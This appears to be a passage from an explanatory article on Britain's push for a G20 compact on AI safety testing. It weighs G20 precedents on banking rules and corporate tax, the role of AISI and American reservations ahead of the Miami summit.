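The G20 cannot compel anyone to participate, and its statements are not legally binding. The country in the chair sets the agenda and leads the drafting, but members normally agree statements by consensus, so any large member can weaken the text by refusing to sign a stronger one.

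The G20's past agreements have had mixed results. After the financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules, at their 2009 London summit. The following year they endorsed tougher capital requirements for banks. No treaty required members to adopt these, but most did, unevenly and over many years. Members had just experienced a banking collapse, and their regulators already had power over banks.

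Tax is a less encouraging precedent. In 2021 the G20 endorsed a deal among more than 130 countries on taxing multinational companies. The deal included a minimum tax, which Britain and the EU put into law. The part meant to replace digital services taxes stalled, so Britain still has its own, which Trump has complained about. In January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. In June of that year the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the main parts of the minimum tax.

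Both cases show that a G20 agreement takes effect mostly through national law. Britain would therefore probably need an AI statute even if the compact succeeded. Waiting for the compact would spare Parliament from having to rewrite a law that turned out to conflict with it. But Burnham would be asking other governments to guarantee independent checks that his own has not put into law, although the EU has.

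### Forecasts and drafts

Burnham told reporters in September that Britain could do something "very significant". AISI gives him a practical advantage because, as Taylor observed, it keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China. He has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, most of which have nothing comparable. That could win support from smaller G20 members, but AISI receives many of its models under terms that may prevent it from sharing what it learns.

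The sceptics have the better evidence for now. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggested, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that his timeline could "shift dramatically". The reported American reservations matter more, and they are consistent with Keegan McBride's warning in September about a British-led network of testers.

The G20 will most likely produce a statement of principles that all its members can sign, similar to the four guardrails and imposing no duties. It produced such a statement in 2019, during Trump's first term, when its members endorsed AI principles that included transparency, safety and accountability. No government gained access to an unreleased model through those principles.

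Britain could instead pursue a "coalition of the willing", as the Enikos headline calls the plan. A partial precedent is the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025, where other members adopted a declaration despite a United States boycott. A smaller group could agree on firmer rules, but without the United States it would have little control over the unreleased models that AISI most wants to see.

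So far Britain has offered the four guardrails and AISI's technical work, but the announcement of the compact included no draft text. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. A useful draft would specify what counts as an incident, how soon a developer must report it and when outside testers get access to a model. The United States chairs the Miami meeting, so Britain will struggle to get the standards discussed there unless American officials agree.
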